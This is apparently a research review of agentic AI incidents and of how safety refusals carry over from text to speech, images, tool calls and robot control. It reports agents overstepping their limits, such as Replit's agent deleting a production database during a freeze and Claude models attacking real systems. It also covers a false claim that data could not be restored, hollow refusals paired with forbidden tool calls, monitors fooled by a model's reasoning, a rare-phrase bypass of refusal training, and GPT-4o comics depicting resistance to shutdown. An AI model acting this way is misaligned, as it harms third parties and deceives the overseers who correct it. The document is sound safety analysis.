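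In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin had declared a freeze, forbidding the agent to change anything, but it ran a command that wiped the production database, which held the application's live data, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized, and the company began separating production databases from those its agent uses for development.

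When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". News reports repeated the word, but text a model generates about its own behavior is poor evidence of the cause. Anthropic learned this from its own security incidents. The company first explained that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, and later regretted relying on what the model had written about its beliefs.

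### Three properties of actions

An agent's actions may be irreversible and may affect third parties, whereas a user can ignore a wrong sentence in a chat, and usually nobody else sees it. Actions can also carry borrowed authority, which text on a screen lacks. The agent works through a person's account, computer or payment card, so an action may succeed because the system on the other side treats the agent as its user and can't tell that the person didn't choose the action.

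Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes a harmless case of an agent acting with its user's authority. Willison, a programmer, asked Claude Fable 5 to find out why a scrollbar had appeared in an application, then stepped away from the computer. A few minutes later, the agent was opening windows in Willison's own browsers to look at the fault. Willison had not told it to control a browser and had assumed it couldn't. Any website open in those browsers would have treated the agent's actions as Willison's.

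| Case | Can someone undo it? | Effect on third parties | Borrowed authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's purchase | Mostly, through a refund | Hardly any | The user's shopping account and card |
| Replit's deletion | Yes, although the agent wrote otherwise | People and companies in the database, if the data had stayed lost | The user's access to live data |
| False police tip | The tip, but not any time spent on it | Police, and possibly a victim's family | None, since anyone can use the form |
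| Medicare portal | Not the access itself | Australian government agencies | None, since the agent had no account |

Whether an action can be undone depends as much on the circumstances as on the action. An agent's false statement about an action can do more damage than the action itself. If Lemkin had believed what Replit's agent wrote about the backup, the loss could have become permanent without the agent deleting anything further.

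In the two cases with borrowed authority, the agent's actions affected the user, who quickly noticed a charge on a card (Fowler) or an empty database (Lemkin). The other two cases affected strangers, who didn't hear about it for 81 and 84 days. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the difference has a plausible explanation. When an agent uses its user's own accounts, the user will see most of its mistakes. When it acts outside those accounts, the user may get exactly the result they wanted and have no reason to complain. If so, the public record will be missing many incidents of the second kind because nobody has found them.

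### Are these ordinary software errors?

A skeptic could say that none of this is new. In 2005, Google released Web Accelerator, a program that loaded links in advance to save time. On some websites it also followed "delete" links, and users lost their data. No one concluded that the program had poor judgment. The websites should not have let a simple link delete anything, and the remedy was better software. By the same reasoning, Replit gave an agent too much access, Anthropic wrote an incomplete list of prohibitions and Australia ran a portal with a security flaw.

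Better permissions would have prevented each of these incidents, but that is true of almost any harmful action, so it can't settle whether the model was also at fault. A better test is to keep the permissions the same and change the model, or what it knows. If the behavior changes, the permissions are not the whole explanation.

The objection is most convincing for Replit, because a tired programmer with the same access could have run the same command, and separate databases protect against either one doing so. But the objection explains the deletion better than it explains the false statement about restoring the data, which no access setting would have caused.

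This explanation also fits the false tip fairly well, since the testers forgot to prohibit forms. Yet a person with the same instructions would probably have skipped the page about a murder. The missing prohibition mattered because the model didn't exercise the judgment that the testers had relied on, perhaps without noticing. In Operator's case, a payment page that only the user could confirm would have prevented the purchase. But OpenAI had already made the agent responsible for asking the user, and it failed to ask.

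The objection explains only why the agent could get into the Medicare portal. Many people must have used the same public interface without trying to take control of the server. The flaw was ordinary, but the agent chose to exploit it when it could have continued the task in other ways or stopped.

The only experimental evidence comes from Anthropic's security incidents. They happened during tests whose instructions said Claude had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had given it access. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that description in September, after rerunning the Mythos 5 incident from various points with altered evidence. In the reruns, clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed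 what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the incident and gave it to several models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All three models faced the same misconfiguration, so it can't explain the difference. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. The incidents required both the misconfiguration and the model's behavior, and a developer can work on either.

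The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts it had searched. That low rate doesn't show that the fault is negligible, because few of those runs can have combined a working internet connection with a task that seemed to require an attack on outsiders. When Anthropic recreated such a situation, Mythos 5 usually took the harmful action.

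Claude Opus 4.7 responded differently. It attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise, although it recognized in its written reasoning that the company was real. It assumed that the attack was allowed because it could reach the company's systems. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer information about permission would therefore have prevented much of the harm in Opus 4.7's case, as the skeptic would expect, but for Mythos 5 that information would have had to be almost impossible to misread.

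Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the incident because Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behavior.

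## Comparisons of the same model across different outputs

An incident involving one kind of output does not show whether the model would have behaved better with another. In a controlled comparison, researchers give the same model the same harmful request and change only the form of the output. If the model refuses in writing but complies when it controls a robot, its refusals have not transferred from text to physical actions.

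Results differ on whether models refuse as consistently in other outputs as they do in text. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's refusals carried over from text to speech almost completely. Seven newer models refused 73% of dangerous requests in writing, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. Part of this disagreement reflects real differences between speech and movement, and part arises because the studies often change more than the type of output.

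### Written tests read aloud

To test GPT-4o's speech, OpenAI reused safety tests it had written for text. OpenAI's speech synthesizer, Voice Engine, read each request aloud, GPT-4o answered in speech, and OpenAI's usual classifier for written replies checked a transcript of the answer. The classifier rated 95% of the text replies and 93% of the spoken replies "not unsafe". OpenAI also measured how often the model did not refuse requests it should answer, and it scored 0.81 in text and 0.82 in audio, so GPT-4o did not keep its safety score in speech by refusing more of everything.

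The share of unsafe replies rose from 5% to 7%. OpenAI did not publish the number of requests, so readers can't rule out chance. The test also changed the input, because GPT-4o heard the requests instead of reading them. Mishearing a few requests could alone explain the difference. OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the output by giving GPT-4o the same written requests and comparing its written replies with its spoken ones.

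The method also has two limitations. A synthesizer reads equations and code badly, so OpenAI left out such tests or rewrote them. It also uses much the same tone for threatening and neutral text. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) covers a wider range of tones, with 16 readings of each of 520 harmful instructions: one neutral, and three intensities each of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness.

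A transcript leaves out the sound of a spoken reply, and a classifier that checks for unsafe content can miss what the reply fails to say. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) points out that a good written reply to someone in distress can acknowledge their feelings, name the danger, make clear who is at fault and tell them what to do. A listener cannot skim, so a spoken reply may have to drop some of this. A reply that offers sympathy but never tells the person to leave a dangerous house contains nothing unsafe, so the classifier would pass it.

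Developers still use the method. In September 2026, *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* reported using 520 harmful requests, which were written instructions converted to speech with Google's synthesizer. OpenAI has since added voice-native tests for GPT-Live.

### Where newer speech studies disagree

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how eight speech models, counting two reasoning variants separately, responded to written and spoken requests in English and Chinese. When the harm was plain from the words, the models refused about as often in speech as in text. In English, Gemini 3 Pro refused 92.1% of clearly spoken requests, compared with 82.5% of written ones.

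*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) offers a reason for this. Many speech models consist of a text model that has already had safety training, with an audio encoder attached. The researchers looked for a pattern in the network's hidden states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and then removed it at different places. To measure the effect, they compared the scores the model gave to refusing and complying words at the start of its reply:

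G = score for refusal − score for compliance

Removing the pattern from the middle and later layers of the text model lowered G the most, while removing it where the audio enters hardly changed G. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a pattern found using the text model alone also worked in the full audio model. If refusal happens mainly inside the text model, the model should still refuse a request that is spoken instead of typed, provided the audio encoder passes on the request's meaning.

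Wang and colleagues asked the models to repeat, format or save credentials such as account numbers and access keys, which the models should have withheld. Gemini 3 Pro leaked them in 23.9% of cases in text and 77.7% in clear speech. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 68.5% to 89.8%. The researchers conclude that text safeguards for credentials do not transfer reliably to speech, but their results show this only for the two Gemini models. The five open model variants all leaked slightly less in speech than in text, though they had little protection in text to begin with, each leaking credentials in at least two thirds of cases.

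*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) found more problems with real voices. Volunteers at seven institutions recorded harmful or stereotyped statements in five European languages, and the researchers gave eight models these recordings with a short written question. The researchers also attached recordings without harmful speech to requests that were entirely written.

Adding even silence or background noise to the same written request made most of the open models give harmful or borderline replies more often. The increase was largest for the open model Voxtral, at up to 20%. Silence adds no meaning, and a speech synthesizer can't mispronounce it, so the mere presence of audio seems to weaken these models' refusals. The proprietary models performed much better. Across all the tests with audio, OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 gave clearly unsafe replies in 1.1% of cases, compared with 21.9%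 for Voxtral.

GPT-realtime-2's good result was partly luck, because in 9.9% of cases it gave a harmless reply only because it had misunderstood the request. Savoldi and colleagues counted these replies separately as "safe by accident". With a better microphone or a clearer speaker, some of them might become harmful. Averaged over the models, the share of unsafe replies was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other four languages, so testing only in English can give a false impression of how well refusals transfer to other languages.

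The direction of the difference also varies between models. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 tended to give more toxic replies to spoken prompts, while Qwen2 gave more toxic replies to written ones, though the differences were small.

These comparisons change the form of the request, so they are good evidence about whether a model recognizes harm in spoken requests, but weaker evidence about whether speaking makes a model behave differently than writing does.

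### The same words, heard and read

Scoring speech by its transcript assumes that words do the same harm whether people read or hear them. In an OpenAI study with more than 3,800 participants, voice conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with another person. This was reassuring about voice, but the study did not compare speech with text, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o is more persuasive aloud than in writing.

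In a 2025 randomized trial by OpenAI and MIT, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. At first, voice seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot, but this advantage shrank among the heaviest users, especially those with the neutral voice.

The researchers assigned the voices at random, but participants largely decided how much to talk. This makes the result for heavy users harder to interpret, because people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. Still, the trial makes it doubtful that a single safety score based on the words can cover both products, since a conversation could pass every content check in both forms and affect users differently.

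### Pictures and written answers

The broadest comparison for images is *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models with 6,802 items across seven tasks. Four tasks require a picture: drawing one from a description, editing one, combining two, and editing one over several turns. The other three require text in reply to a written request, a picture of a written request, or a picture with a question. Many items consist of parts that look harmless separately but produce something harmful together.

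Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B each judged every output. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also tested, so it judged its own written answers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of the three judges' verdicts, weighted so that every category of harm counts equally. The table gives the ASR in percent for six of the systems, and a dash means the system doesn't support the task.

| System | Drawing | Editing | Combining | Several edits | Written request | Picture of a request | Picture and question |
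|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 26.5 | 36.0 |
| BAGEL | 66.8 | 55.0 | – | 60.2 | 54.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 26.1 | 17.4 | 44.3 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 | 40.2 | 28.2 | 19.4 | 43.1 | 42.5 | 41.9 |
| Show-o | 60.6 | – | – | – | 15.5 | 0.0 | 5.3 |

GPT-5 averages about 30.4% on the image tasks and 8.1% on the text tasks. (An appendix gives the image average as 32.97%, but this is probably a copying error, since it matches Gemini 2.5's average on the text tasks.) The measured level of risk varied considerably between judges. For GPT-5's answers to written requests, the ASR was 2.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 12.3% with GPT-5 Nano. But all three judges rated GPT-5 worse on every image task than on any text task, so the gap appears whichever judge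 is used.

It is less clear that the gap measures refusal transfer, because Lee and colleagues built the image tasks from 781 descriptions of harmful pictures and the text tasks from a different set of 1,226 descriptions. Cybersecurity, privacy and economic harm appear only among the text items, and violations of legal rights only among the image items. Tasks within each group share the same intended outcomes, so drawing can be compared fairly with editing. The comparison between drawing and writing is less fair, because a model may refuse a request for a forged diploma more or less readily than a request for malware. A closer test would be to request the same forged letter once as text and once as a picture.

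The Gemini row also combines two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made the pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the text, so the difference between them is little evidence about transfer within one network. GPT-5 handled both through a single interface, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether one network produced both.

GPT-5 usually declined text requests in its own words. In the image tasks, every refusal from both commercial systems was a block by the software around the model, which returned an error or nothing. A weaker filter on images could therefore produce the same gap as poor transfer inside the model.

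The open models showed no working safety filters and did not refuse, so we can't use their scores to test whether refusals transfer, but we can use them to see how ability affects ASR. Of the twelve systems that both draw from a description and answer written requests, eleven had a higher ASR when drawing, and the twelfth, Nexus-GEN, had nearly the same ASR for both. Averaged over all tasks, however, Nexus-GEN, OmniGen2 and UniWorld-V1 had a lower ASR for images than for text, mainly because of two difficult tasks, combining pictures and making several edits.

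Lee and colleagues suspect that these models often fail to understand such instructions and produce an arbitrary picture that happens to be harmless. Similarly, Show-o's ASR on pictures of written requests may be 0.0% because the model can't read them. Its successor, Show-o2, uses a more capable text model and has an ASR of 54.1% on written requests, compared with Show-o's 15.5%. Making a model better at following instructions could therefore be enough to make it look less safe.

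GPT-5 is therefore the strongest evidence for a gap in a product, but it does not establish the cause. The filter, the choice of requests, and the network could each contribute, as could modal aphasia, in which a model can draw something that it cannot describe correctly.

### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

When a model can call tools, researchers can compare its text with its tool calls from the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models as office assistants in areas such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law, giving them simulated tools that contained invented personal data. Most of the harmful scenarios used a jailbreak, a request worded to get around a model's refusals, but two of the seven in each area used a direct request.

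The researchers recorded whether the model attempted a forbidden tool call and whether its final written reply refused without revealing personal data. Their main measure is the share of runs in which it did both. Dividing this by the share of refusals gives the probability that a refusal was hollow:

P(forbidden call | written refusal) = P(forbidden call and written refusal) / P(written refusal)

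With instructions that encouraged tool use, this was 211 of 266 refusals (79%) for GPT-5.2 and 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the instructions stressed safety instead, the figure ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2.

When a model's written refusal conflicts with its tool calls, it may have refused too late, because the tools run before the final reply. For example, a model may open a database, find patient records in it and then refuse to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that their measure counts this the same as a model that takes the data and then writes a refusal. Opening the records may already be a breach, but refusing too late is a different fault from writing a refusal without acting on it. A late refusal cannot explain other runs, in which GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in place of personal data in its reply while its tool call contained the real values.

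With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But it made no tool call at all in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore attribute most of Claude's lead to avoiding tools. That seems a little unfair, since a model that refuses immediately has no reason to call a tool. Excluding runs without calls removes many of the refusals the test was meant to measure.

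Cartagena and Teixeira propose that models choose their words and their tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mainly affected the words. Their results are evidence against a strong version of this idea. Adding a few sentences about privacy and authorization to the instructions raised GPT-5.2's share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%, and all six models improved. If written instructions can change tool calls this much, the two processes must overlap considerably. The training may have taught the models what to write in a refusal without teaching them to decide whether to refuse before they act.

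*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2024) made a cleaner comparison between chatting and acting by giving GPT-4o harmful requests both as a chatbot and as an agent that controlled a web browser. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) gives the attack success rate as 12% in chat and 74% when the browser agent was asked directly. The survey also describes a web agent that did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the underlying model had refused all of them in chat.

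GPT-4o is now several generations old. A browser agent receives web pages and extra instructions as well as the request, so the comparison changes the whole setting, not just the output. But companies make the same change when they turn a chatbot into an agent, and a chat test would have badly underestimated the risk.

### From a written plan to a robot arm

The most recent evidence on actions comes from robots. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) gave seven current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, five dangerous tasks for a two-armed robot: stab a doll, put a can of compressed air on a burner, put a screwdriver into a toaster, put a lithium power bank into a pot of water, and pour ammonia and bleach into one cup. Some instructions didn't name the danger, so the model had to realize, for example, that "the can" contained compressed air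 and could explode if heated.

The researchers gave the same models the same tasks and changed how the models responded. These are the average refusal rates across models and tasks, in writing and in a simulation of the robot.

| What the model produces | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Written instructions for a user | 73% |
| A written plan, after being told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| A program that moves the robot | 25% |
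| Positions for the robot's grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects in the scene | 18% |
| Angles for the robot's joints, using camera images | 19% |

The row with the list of objects addresses the simplest explanation for the difference, that a model looking through a camera doesn't know what the objects are. Given the same list of names, the models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 written plans, the toaster task in 53 and the power bank task in 68, but they refused none of these tasks when they controlled the grippers.

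Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with six of the models on a real robot. With gripper control, the models refused 18% of 612 trials, almost the same rate as in the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every written request and GPT-6 Sol had refused 76% of them, but neither refused any of their 201 trials on the robot. Three models also controlled the joints directly and refused 41% of 252 trials, compared with 31% in the simulation. Part of this increase came from GPT-6 Astra, which refused half of its toaster trials because it could not verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool.

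The doll task gave a different result. Both Claude models agreed every time a user asked in writing for help with it, but models controlling the robot refused it more than any other task. On the real robot with gripper control, models refused 70 of 118 doll trials. The two Sol models refused none of their 40 trials, so the other four models refused about 90% of theirs.

Many of these refusals depended on the possibility that the doll was a real baby. A picture can therefore make a model either more or less careful, and an average over five tasks depends heavily on which five the researchers chose. They also used only one wording for each task. The percentages could change a lot with other tasks, but one model's fall from 100% to zero is hard to attribute to wording.

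The models' notes during the trials help explain the fall. No model mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in 174 trials where it complied with the burner request, although the same models named these dangers in text. Claude Fable 5.1 read the ammonia and bleach labels in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour in 18 of those 21. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized the doll as a doll in three attempts and stabbed it. Stabbing a doll hurts nobody, but the model had refused to do it in every written sample.

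*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) examines robot models that output only movements and have no way to refuse. Before robot training, a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly using the hidden states of the underlying language models. After robot training, it was much less accurate, especially when the instruction only implied the harm. One of the two robot models looked safer only because it failed at every instruction that included a reason, harmful or not.

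### When refusals carry over

To refuse, a model has to notice the harm and then act on what it noticed. If it never refuses by accident, the two steps multiply:

P(refuse) = P(notice the harm) × P(refuse | it noticed)

Refusals carry over best when neither step changes much. In a clearly spoken request for something illegal, the harm is in the words, and the model can answer with the same refusal it learned in text. GPT-4o's read-aloud test and the direct requests in *VoxSafeBench* are of this kind, so good results on them provide little evidence about robots or about requests in which the danger comes from the situation.

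Models can miss a danger that they have to see or hear, even when text models respond appropriately to the same danger described in writing. Wang and colleagues used a speech synthesizer to put ordinary requests, such as how to use a power drill, into a child's voice. The best speech model adapted its answer to the child in 49.3% of cases, and GPT-4o's audio model never did. When the request stated in writing that the speaker was a child, the best of three text models responded appropriately in 92.5% of cases.

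A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still carry it out. Gemini 3 Flash identified 98.0% of spoken English requests involving credentials as sensitive when asked to judge them, but leaked the credentials in 88.8% of the same cases. The gap also appears in text, where the same model flagged 78.4% of written English jailbreaks as unsafe but refused only 17.4% of them. If an agent carries out a request that it can recognize as harmful, developers should therefore check whether the model does the same in text before attributing the failure to the tool or robot.

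Training in the new output can help where transfer fails. In *HazardArena* (2026), researchers trained a robot model called π0 only on safe tasks, and a real robot arm then completed hazardous versions of them in 39.6% of trials. Adding examples of refusal to the training cut this to 0.4%. Success on the safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4% compared with 46.0%, so the robot had not become too clumsy or too cautious to work. The researchers warn that a low completion rate alone does not prove refusal, because an arm can also fail partway through a hazardous task, for example by dropping a knife while moving it toward someone.

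## Experiments on why safety training in text misses image output

Lee and colleagues found that most models that can output both text and images produced harmful images more readily than harmful text, but their comparison could not establish why. To look for causes, researchers have taught models new words, facts and refusals in one output and checked whether these also appear in the other. Often they don't, even when the same network produces both.

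### Posters that ChatGPT-5 could draw but not describe

In August 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations without web search, to describe them in words. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drawings failed about 6% of the requirements for an accurate poster, while the descriptions failed about 45%. The researchers named the effect after aphasia, a loss of language in people.

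ChatGPT-5 drew the poster for the second Harry Potter film almost perfectly. But when it described the poster, it gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and included Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which are on the poster.

The list of requirements was somewhat unfair to the descriptions. Whenever ChatGPT-5 invented something major, such as an extra character, the researchers added a requirement that it be absent, and nearly all of these inventions were in descriptions. The researchers published full counts for one round of grading, in which 21 of the 143 requirements were of this kind. Without these, the descriptions failed 43 of 122 requirements (35%) and the pictures failed six (5%), so most of the gap remains.

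The result comes only from ChatGPT-5, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and two versions of Grok could not draw the posters accurately enough for the test. If ChatGPT-5 uses a separate network for drawing, it is also unsurprising that its text network can't describe the posters.

### Training only the language backbone

Aerni and colleagues therefore used two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. Each has a central language model, called the backbone, and other parts that convert images to and from the form the backbone uses. The researchers froze the other parts and trained only the backbone.

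They first paired 600 invented names with synthetic portraits, one for every combination of four eye colors, six hair colors, five hairstyles and five accessories. After training, both models could draw a face with the right features from the name alone. On multiple-choice questions about the same people, the models were about a third as accurate as when drawing, barely above the roughly 20% expected from guessing.

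A model could pass that drawing test by memorizing whole pictures. The researchers checked for this with 840 abstract images, in which every color, pattern, position and shape had a made-up name. They trained the models on 80% of the combinations, and both models also drew the other 20% accurately, so they had learned to draw what each word stood for. But they could not translate the words. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, yet when asked which position a made-up word stood for, it did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. For shapes, it was right 23% of the time, compared with 14% from guessing.

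The researchers trained only the backbone, so everything the models learned had to be in the weights that also answer written questions, not in a separate image component. Sharing a network is supposed to make good behavior carry over between outputs, but here it was not enough.

A likely reason for modal aphasia is that the models were trained to produce pictures from names, but never descriptions from names. Aerni and colleagues liken this to the "reversal curse" in text models, where a model trained on "A is B" often fails when a question starts from B. If the direction of training is the cause, modal aphasia should be weaker for things that people often describe in writing, and a commercial model trained on millions of captions may show less of it than these experiments suggest. Harmon's results are weaker evidence than Janus-Pro's, because Harmon answers written questions poorly in general.

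### Facts that cross over, and facts that don't

Later work found some transfer. Li, Hong and colleagues used only pictures to teach three other models 350 invented facts, such as the number on a fictional player's jersey (*Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, 2026). The table gives the percentage of facts each model got right. Guessing would get 16% right in text.

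| Model | In pictures | In text | In text, after extra training | After extra training, drawing before it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31 | 9 | 17 | 21 |
| GLM-Omni | 54 | 15 | 27 | 41 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61 | 20 | 29 | 35 |

The extra training used half of the invented people and objects, and included examples in which the model draws a picture, looks at it and answers a question in a single response. The last two columns give results for the other half, so the models had learned something general about putting pictures into words. Aerni and colleagues had suspected that models might need to draw while they reason. They had told ChatGPT-5 to visualize each poster before describing it, which didn't help, but unlike the models in the last column, ChatGPT-5 could not draw at that point.

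Much of the knowledge still did not transfer between images and text. SenseNova-U1 drew 88% of the jersey numbers correctly but got none right in text, with or without the extra training. Transfer depends heavily on the model and the kind of fact. This may be why studies of transfer often reach different conclusions, as *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) observes.

Safety training in text can affect image output only if what a model learns in words carries over to its pictures. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, edited facts in the text part of three unified models, for example to make apples blue, and then asked for pictures without mentioning the new facts. The edits changed up to 92% of written answers for one type of fact, but the new facts appeared in only 18.5% of pictures even with the best combination of model and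 editing method.

In these models, the language model sends a signal to a separate image generator. Gao and colleagues measured how much an edit changed that signal with

1 − cos(a, b)

where a is the average signal before the edit and b the average signal after it. The result is 0 if the two point in the same direction. In a model called Ovis-U1, one editing method changed the signal by only 0.018. When the model wrote down what it knew about the object before drawing, the change was 0.154, and the share of correct pictures rose from 9.7% to 28.3%. The edit had therefore changed the model's answers without changing much of what the image generator received. Some of the remaining failures say little about transfer, since certain facts, such as who created something, are hard to show in any picture.

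Training a model's image output directly may also take longer. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), the model Show-o needed far more training to change its images than to change its text answers.

### A refusal that missed a rare phrase

Aerni and colleagues also tested how modal aphasia could affect safety. They imagined a developer who wants a model to refuse to generate any pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for dangerous content. The developer doesn't know that the model has learned an obscure phrase for feet, like the code words some online forums use for illegal material.

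The researchers first trained Janus-Pro to draw feet when a prompt contains "secondary balance units", a phrase that had fewer than ten Google results. Then, acting as the developer, they trained the model to give a fixed refusal to 110 requests for pictures of feet, including some with deliberate misspellings. They also trained it on 110 harmless requests so that it would keep drawing everything else.

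The finished models refused 89% of requests that mentioned feet but only 24% of requests that used the rare phrase. They refused none of the harmless requests.

That 24% is an average of three training runs with very different results. Two of the three models never refused the rare phrase, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. The researchers sampled more than a thousand replies to the phrase from each model, so each model's refusal rate is precise, but three runs are too few to predict whether a fourth model would refuse almost always or never. The developer in the story could not find out by testing, because they would need to know the phrase.

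The experiment shows a possible route around text-based safety training but doesn't measure how common such routes are, because the researchers chose the phrase, taught it to the model and knew to type it. They also did not isolate modal aphasia as the cause, since a text model trained to refuse requests about feet might miss an unfamiliar synonym too. To check, researchers could teach another copy of the model, in writing, that secondary balance units are feet, and then repeat the refusal training. If refusals of the phrase rose to nearly 89%, the missing link between picture and word would be the likely cause, but if they stayed near 24%, the model had probably learned to refuse only particular words.

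Another test removed the models' chance to refuse. Janus-Pro can respond to a request by beginning either a sentence or a picture, but in its standard drawing mode the software inserts the marker that starts a picture. The trained models still drew feet in this mode. Training had taught them when to decline, but had not removed their ability to draw what they were supposed to decline. A product that always uses such a mode gets no benefit from refusals learned in text, however well the model understands the request. An output classifier that checks the finished picture would be unaffected by either the phrase or the marker.

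Safety training in text can still help with images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) strengthened the internal pattern that accompanies refusals in text and found that this also made models safer when they received harmful images and videos. The work does not cover images that models generate.

### When safety weakens in text too

All of this assumes that a unified model still behaves safely in text. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Uni-SafeBench, a set of 2,939 harmful requests across seven tasks. One task, with 630 requests, involves only text, so it allows a direct comparison between a unified model and the text model it was built from.

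An automated judge rated each reply twice, once with a summary of the request's harmful intent and once without. A reply counted as safe only if it passed both times. Human raters agreed with more than 95% of the judge's ratings on the text task, so errors by the judge can't explain the larger differences in the table.

| Unified model | Original text model | Safe replies, original model | Safe replies, unified model |
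|---|---|---|---|
| Tar-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 96.5% | 87.6% |
| Harmon | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 96.5% | 79.7% |
| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 98.1% | 89.4% |
| Tar-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 98.1% | 66.0% |
| BAGEL | Qwen2.5-7B | 98.1% | 51.4% |

Every unified model was less safe than the original model it was built from. The share of BAGEL's replies that were unsafe rose from about one in 50 to almost half, on a task that involves no images. Much of the safety training no longer works even in text, so poor transfer from text to images may not be the main problem when such a model draws something harmful.

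Peng and colleagues also compare Janus-Pro, which gave safe replies 63.5% of the time, with DeepSeek-VL-Chat, which did so 97.8% of the time. That comparison is misleading because Janus-Pro's developers started from a language model without safety training. DeepSeek-VL-Base, a related model that also lacks safety training, scored 64.8%, so there is hardly any evidence that training Janus-Pro to generate images made it less safe.

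As a possible explanation, the researchers examined the first token of each reply, where a refusal usually begins. They measured how evenly the probability was spread over possible tokens by its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is near zero when the model strongly favors one token. They also added up the probabilities of tokens that typically begin a refusal.

| Model | Entropy | Probability of the likeliest token | Probability of refusal tokens |
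|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.097 | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Tar-7B | 0.537 | 85.7% | 17.3% |
| BAGEL | 2.880 | 28.7% | 0.002% |

Peng and colleagues suggest that learning to generate varied outputs makes the model less decisive about refusing. This explanation fits BAGEL better than Tar-7B, which still gave its first token a fairly high probability, but that token usually didn't begin a refusal. How often a model favors a refusal token is also only loosely related to safety. BAGEL almost never favored one, yet half of its replies were safe. The original Qwen model favored one 94% of the time, but the judge counted only 27% of its replies as explicit refusals.

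A simpler explanation is that any further training can weaken a model's safeguards unless the developer repeats the safety training. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that current unified models generally receive no new safety training after unification, and that they can't attribute the loss of safety to any single part of the process. Qwen2.5-VL, which received safety training and learned to understand images but not generate them, gave safe replies 98.7% of the time. To separate the two explanations, a developer could give two copies of one text model the same amount of extra training, with image generation included for only one of them. If both copies lost the same amount of safety, learning to generate images would not be the cause.

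### GPT-4o's comics about itself

Safety training also shapes how a chatbot describes itself, and this effect may not fully carry over to images either. *Show, not tell: GPT-4o is more opinionated in images than in text*, an early exploration posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, prompted GPT-4o to draw comics about situations such as OpenAI changing its goals or shutting it down, and compared them with its written answers about similar situations. In the comics, GPT-4o more readily depicted itself as resisting the change to its goals and as upset about the shutdown.

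One interpretation is that the comics reveal dispositions that training in text had hidden. OpenAI has trained GPT-4o on how to write about itself and probably much less on how to draw itself. The experiments with planted facts make this interpretation plausible, since changes in what a model writes often don't carry over to what it draws.

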